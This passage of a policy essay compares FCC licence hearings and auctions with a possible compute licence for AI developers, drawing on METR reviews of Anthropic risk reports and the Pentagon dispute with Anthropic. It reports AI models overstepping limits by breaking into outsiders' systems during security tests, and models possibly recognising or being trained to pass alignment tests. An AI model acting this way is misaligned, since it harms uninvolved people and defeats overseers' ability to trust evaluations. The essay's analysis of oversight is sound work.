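| Noncommercial points | Free | Published points for checkable facts | No profit for four years | Applicants arranging to look local |

The cellular lotteries had no vague standard to argue about, but speculators still entered because winners could resell their licenses at full price. Noncommercial licenses are also free, yet the FCC has settled well over a hundred contests for them on published points. The comparison is rough because a channel reserved for colleges and churches is probably worth much less than a cellular license. Still, it suggests that a government can give away something valuable without much waste if winners can't resell it for a profit and the agency chooses them based on facts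 it can check.

### The same weaknesses in a compute license

Nobody could own a radio channel, but AI companies buy or rent their own chips, so a compute license would be permission to use machines a company already had. The permission could still be very valuable. Gan quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, customers or internal work, and states that demand has historically exceeded supply. A company in that position would pay for permission to use more. It would fight even harder against a cut, which could leave it paying for idle machines. Many awards would therefore look more like RKO's renewals than a contest among newcomers.

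"Safety" is a narrower standard than "public interest", but it covers many things that a company can do well or badly. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of the AI companies, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that he thought were inconsistent with its stated concerns about AI. One was dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Dario Amodei's reply. Amodei called four of the items ordinary business, accepted that Anthropic could have handled three others better, and defended the changes to its safety policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as strict filters against biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

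Calvin and Amodei argued mostly about how much each item should count. A regulator comparing four developers would have four pairs of lists like these. Without fixed weights, it could choose almost any winner, as the FCC could in Boston.

Promises about safety can also fail without anyone outside noticing. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not cover contractors' chats until April 2026. An auditor with access to the company's logs could probably have found this gap.

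Promises about research would be harder to check. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend, over four years, 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on keeping superintelligent AI under control. To enforce a pledge like that, a regulator would have to decide which projects counted. Gan points out that compute is easy to detect and count, but safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable.

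Resale may be the easiest weakness to remove, because a law could forbid developers to transfer their shares, and auditors could check who was running jobs on which machines. But a careful developer could still use its share to train a model and then license it to a careless company, or a careless company could buy the developer. Unlike the broadcasting law, a compute law could make the buyer compete for the developer's share again.

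### Divisible shares, few developers and fast models

Because compute can be divided, a regulator could give the safer of two developers 55 units and the other 45. Mistakes would then do less harm and be easier to correct. The FCC rarely took away a station because the penalty was so severe, but a compute regulator could cut a developer's share by five percent and restore it the next year.

Dividing compute would also give every developer a reason to dispute its share. An applicant for a channel had to show that it was the best of the group, but a developer would only have to show that it deserved a little more than it got. A very small share might also be worth little if it was not enough to train a competitive model. And if the law gave each applicant a right to a hearing, a court could apply *Ashbacker* whenever the requests added up to more than the cap.

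Only a few companies develop the most capable models. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in a pilot assessment for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems and their risks. METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. With so few companies, a regulator could examine each one closely every year and rely more on its record than on its promises.

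Favoritism would be harder to detect with so few AI developers. Critics of the FCC could study many television awards and check whether the agency's stated criteria explained them, but four developers would never provide enough cases for such a test. An auction might not work well either, because three or four bidders who know each other's businesses could guess the most the others would pay and keep prices low.

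AI models also change much faster than broadcasting did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If a decision took three years, as a routine broadcast hearing could, the models it was based on would be badly out of date.

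The regulator could let developers keep working while it decided, as the FCC let WHDH in Boston keep broadcasting. Viewers probably lost little if the wrong company ran the station during that time, but a careless AI developer could do serious damage before the regulator reached a decision.

### When the highest bidder does the most harm

A bad television station mostly disappoints its own viewers, but an AI model can harm people who have never used it. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network, and deliberately left its internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations that had no part in it. The testers had turned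 off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the result does not show how often the version customers use would do this.

A company deciding how much to bid for compute has little reason to count this kind of harm. Coase expected neighboring radio stations to bargain over interference, which they could do because each knew who the other was. People whose computers a model might break into next year can't bargain with its developer. Courts could make developers pay for the damage afterwards, which would give those with dangerous models a reason to bid less. But liability works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company could go bankrupt and leave others to pay the rest, much as winners in the C block auction could abandon licenses that turned out to be bad bargains.

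This invented example compares ways to choose among three firms that want one compute license. Expected harm is the average cost to other people, weighted by the likelihood of each kind of damage. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the license to the firm | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Expected harm to others | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Net benefit to society | 40 | 60 | 45 |

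B is the best choice, but A can outbid it. Suppose the regulator knows each firm's true harm and the winner has to keep the license. The methods then give these results:

| Method | Winner | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary auction | A | 40 |
| Lottery | Each firm has a one-in-three chance | 48.3 on average |
| Ideal hearing that costs nothing | B | 60 |
| Ideal hearing in which each firm spends 10 on its case | B | 30 |
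| Auction open only to firms with harm under 30 | B | 60 |
| Scoring auction | B | 60 |

A hearing that chooses the right firm can still do worse than a lottery, or even an ordinary auction, if the applicants spend enough on lawyers. In practice, some of their spending might go to real safety work, which would make the hearing better than this example suggests. If the winner could freely resell the license, B or C would sell it to A at a price between what the license is worth to the seller and 100. The net benefit to society would then be 40 under every method, minus whatever the firms had spent on a hearing.

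In a scoring auction, the bidder with the best combination of price and measured quality wins. The economist Yeon-Koo Che worked out much of the theory in 1993, for buyers who care about both price and quality. In this example, the regulator scores each firm by subtracting its expected harm from its bid. A can bid up to 100, for a score of 40, and C can bid up to 50, for a score of 45. B beats them both by bidding just over 65.

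The auction with a harm limit also picks B, which needs to bid only a little over 50 to beat C. A limit is simpler, but it can exclude the wrong firm. If A's harm were 35, its net benefit would be 65 and a scoring auction would correctly choose it, but the limit would exclude it. Scoring also gives every firm a reason to become safer, because each million dollars of harm a firm prevents lets it bid a million less for the same score. Under the limit, a firm has no reason to reduce its harm further once that harm is below 30.

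The outcome changes if A can make its harm look like 10 when it is really 60. A then qualifies for the limited auction and wins it by bidding just over 80. It also wins the scoring auction, where a bid just over 70 beats B's best score of 60. Either way, society gets a net benefit of 40 instead of 60. A gains about 20 from the license in the limited auction and 30 in the scoring auction, so it could afford to spend more on deceiving the scorers. Because scoring rewards every reduction in measured harm, it gives firms the strongest reason both to become safer and to fake being safer. A hearing has the same problem, since officials will choose B only if they see through A's claims.

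If the regulator can divide the licensed compute, it could give each firm a third. The net benefit would be 48.3, the same as the lottery's average, if each firm's value and harm shrank in proportion to its share. Dividing the compute would avoid the risk of giving it all to A, but the regulator would still need to measure harm to do better than 48.3.

### Whether safety is easier to measure than the public interest

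In one respect, safety should be easier to measure than the merit of broadcast programming, because it involves questions of fact, such as whether a model helped someone break into a hospital's computers. Whether a town needs more news or more opera is partly a matter of taste, and the First Amendment limits how far officials can impose theirs. A regulator could also test its criteria by checking whether its predictions about safety came true, as the D.C. Circuit wanted the FCC to do with the integration credit.

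The worst harms, however, are too rare to measure this way. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each month and another has a 5 percent chance. There is about a 48 percent chance that both would get through a year without one, and their records would then look the same. Even if a developer's risk never changed, it would take about 25 years without a catastrophe to establish with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 percent a month. A regulator therefore has to judge developers by smaller incidents, tests and arguments about what might happen.

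Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, makes eight main claims. One is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report supports this with four narrower claims that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", based on evidence such as experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. It acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, which would make good test results less reassuring.

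If a rival described the same risk as merely "unlikely", a regulator could not tell whether the rival's models were more dangerous or whether it had chosen its words more cautiously. FCC examiners similarly gave applicants "slight" and "very slight" preferences, and applicants spent years arguing over their combined weight.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because its safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A regulator that looked only at the overall risk rating could reward a developer for having weaker models rather than better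 safety practices.

The review was limited. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have removed passages or blocked publication, though it did neither. The review came out on October 20, which was 97 days after the date the risk report applied to. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5, a newer model that the report did not cover.

Other reviews have also found Anthropic's conclusions more convincing than the evidence it gave for them. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models that automate research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning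 threshold.

METR had much better access to internal data for its separate November assessment of how fast Anthropic was advancing, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but such secrecy would be a serious obstacle to a comparative hearing, where each applicant could normally see and attack its rivals' evidence. A regulator would have to reveal valuable secrets to competitors or decide partly on evidence that the losers could not see, which would make it harder to show that the decision was fair.

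Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying safety claims. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, writes that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra considers the companies' claims too general to prove or disprove, so investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge both the companies and the evaluators.

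The FCC also scored applicants on qualities it did not claim to understand well. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (D.C. Cir. 1993), Judge Williams noted that the agency gave credit for owner-managers while disclaiming any "particular expertise in finance or business management". An agency that can't measure what it cares about tends to measure something else. Blake describes how the hearing system led to counting the seconds that stations devoted to public affairs and requiring interviews with leaders from sixteen categories of public life. A compute regulator could easily end up counting safety tests without learning whether they would detect a dangerous model.

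Searching for incidents is more informative, but the results depend on how thoroughly a company looks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases of its models breaking into outsiders' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked some others in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

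Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic because Anthropic disclosed it or let outsiders examine it. In a contest for compute, that openness could count against the company. A developer that had searched 1,000 transcripts and found nothing would have a cleaner record than one that had searched 481 million and found four break-ins. RKO lost its Boston station for hiding what it knew, but a penalty for concealment wouldn't apply to a company that never looked for problems. The regulator would have to make every developer run the same searches, and perhaps give credit for reporting problems promptly.

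Some safety practices are already much easier to check than anything in a broadcast hearing. An auditor can find out whether a filter was running, who could copy a model, or how quickly a company reported a break-in. These checks could show that a developer falls below a minimum standard. A ranking would also require comparing careful developers with each other, and the checks are much weaker evidence of which one is safer.

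### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

A government that can measure safety well might still have other reasons to favor or punish a developer. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI contractors to allow "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion, Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept the new term, and it refused on February 26.

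On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that President Trump also banned Anthropic throughout the government and that Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

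The department argued that it could not let a private company dictate how the government used its tools in a national security emergency, S&P Global reported in March. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael noted that Anthropic could change how its models behaved and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it could not switch Claude off remotely. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violated fundamental rights.

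Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, and the courts reached opposite results. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. In August she struck down one of the designations, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

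In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views. The law covered the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it failed, and the majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. Each new version of Claude reflected the company's training choices, and the department could not keep using an old one forever. The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other law, which defined a supply chain risk more narrowly.

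Judge Karen Henderson, who had sat on the *Bechtel* panel in 1993, dissented. She thought Congress had meant to cover sabotage and deception, not a contractor that openly enforced limits on its own product. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote in November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018.

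The department had a fair point that a military can't plan around software whose maker may object to how it is used. That justified buying from someone else, but it is a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on non-military work.

Anthropic saw its ban on autonomous weapons as a safety practice, while the Defense Department treated it as a security risk. If a law awarded compute for "safety" without defining the word, one administration could give a developer more compute for such a ban and the next could take that compute away. The agency could give sincere, well-written reasons for both decisions, and a court that deferred to it might uphold both, as the D.C. Circuit did when it accepted the FCC's opposite weightings of the applicants in Boston.

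A compute license would also give the government more power over developers than it has as a customer. Anthropic could turn down the Defense Department's terms and keep selling Claude to everyone else, though the consequences were serious. If it had also needed the government's permission to use its own computers, refusing could have left it unable to build its next model. A compute regulator might get its way without cutting anyone's share, just as the FCC made CBS's owner worry about a merger without taking away CBS's licenses.
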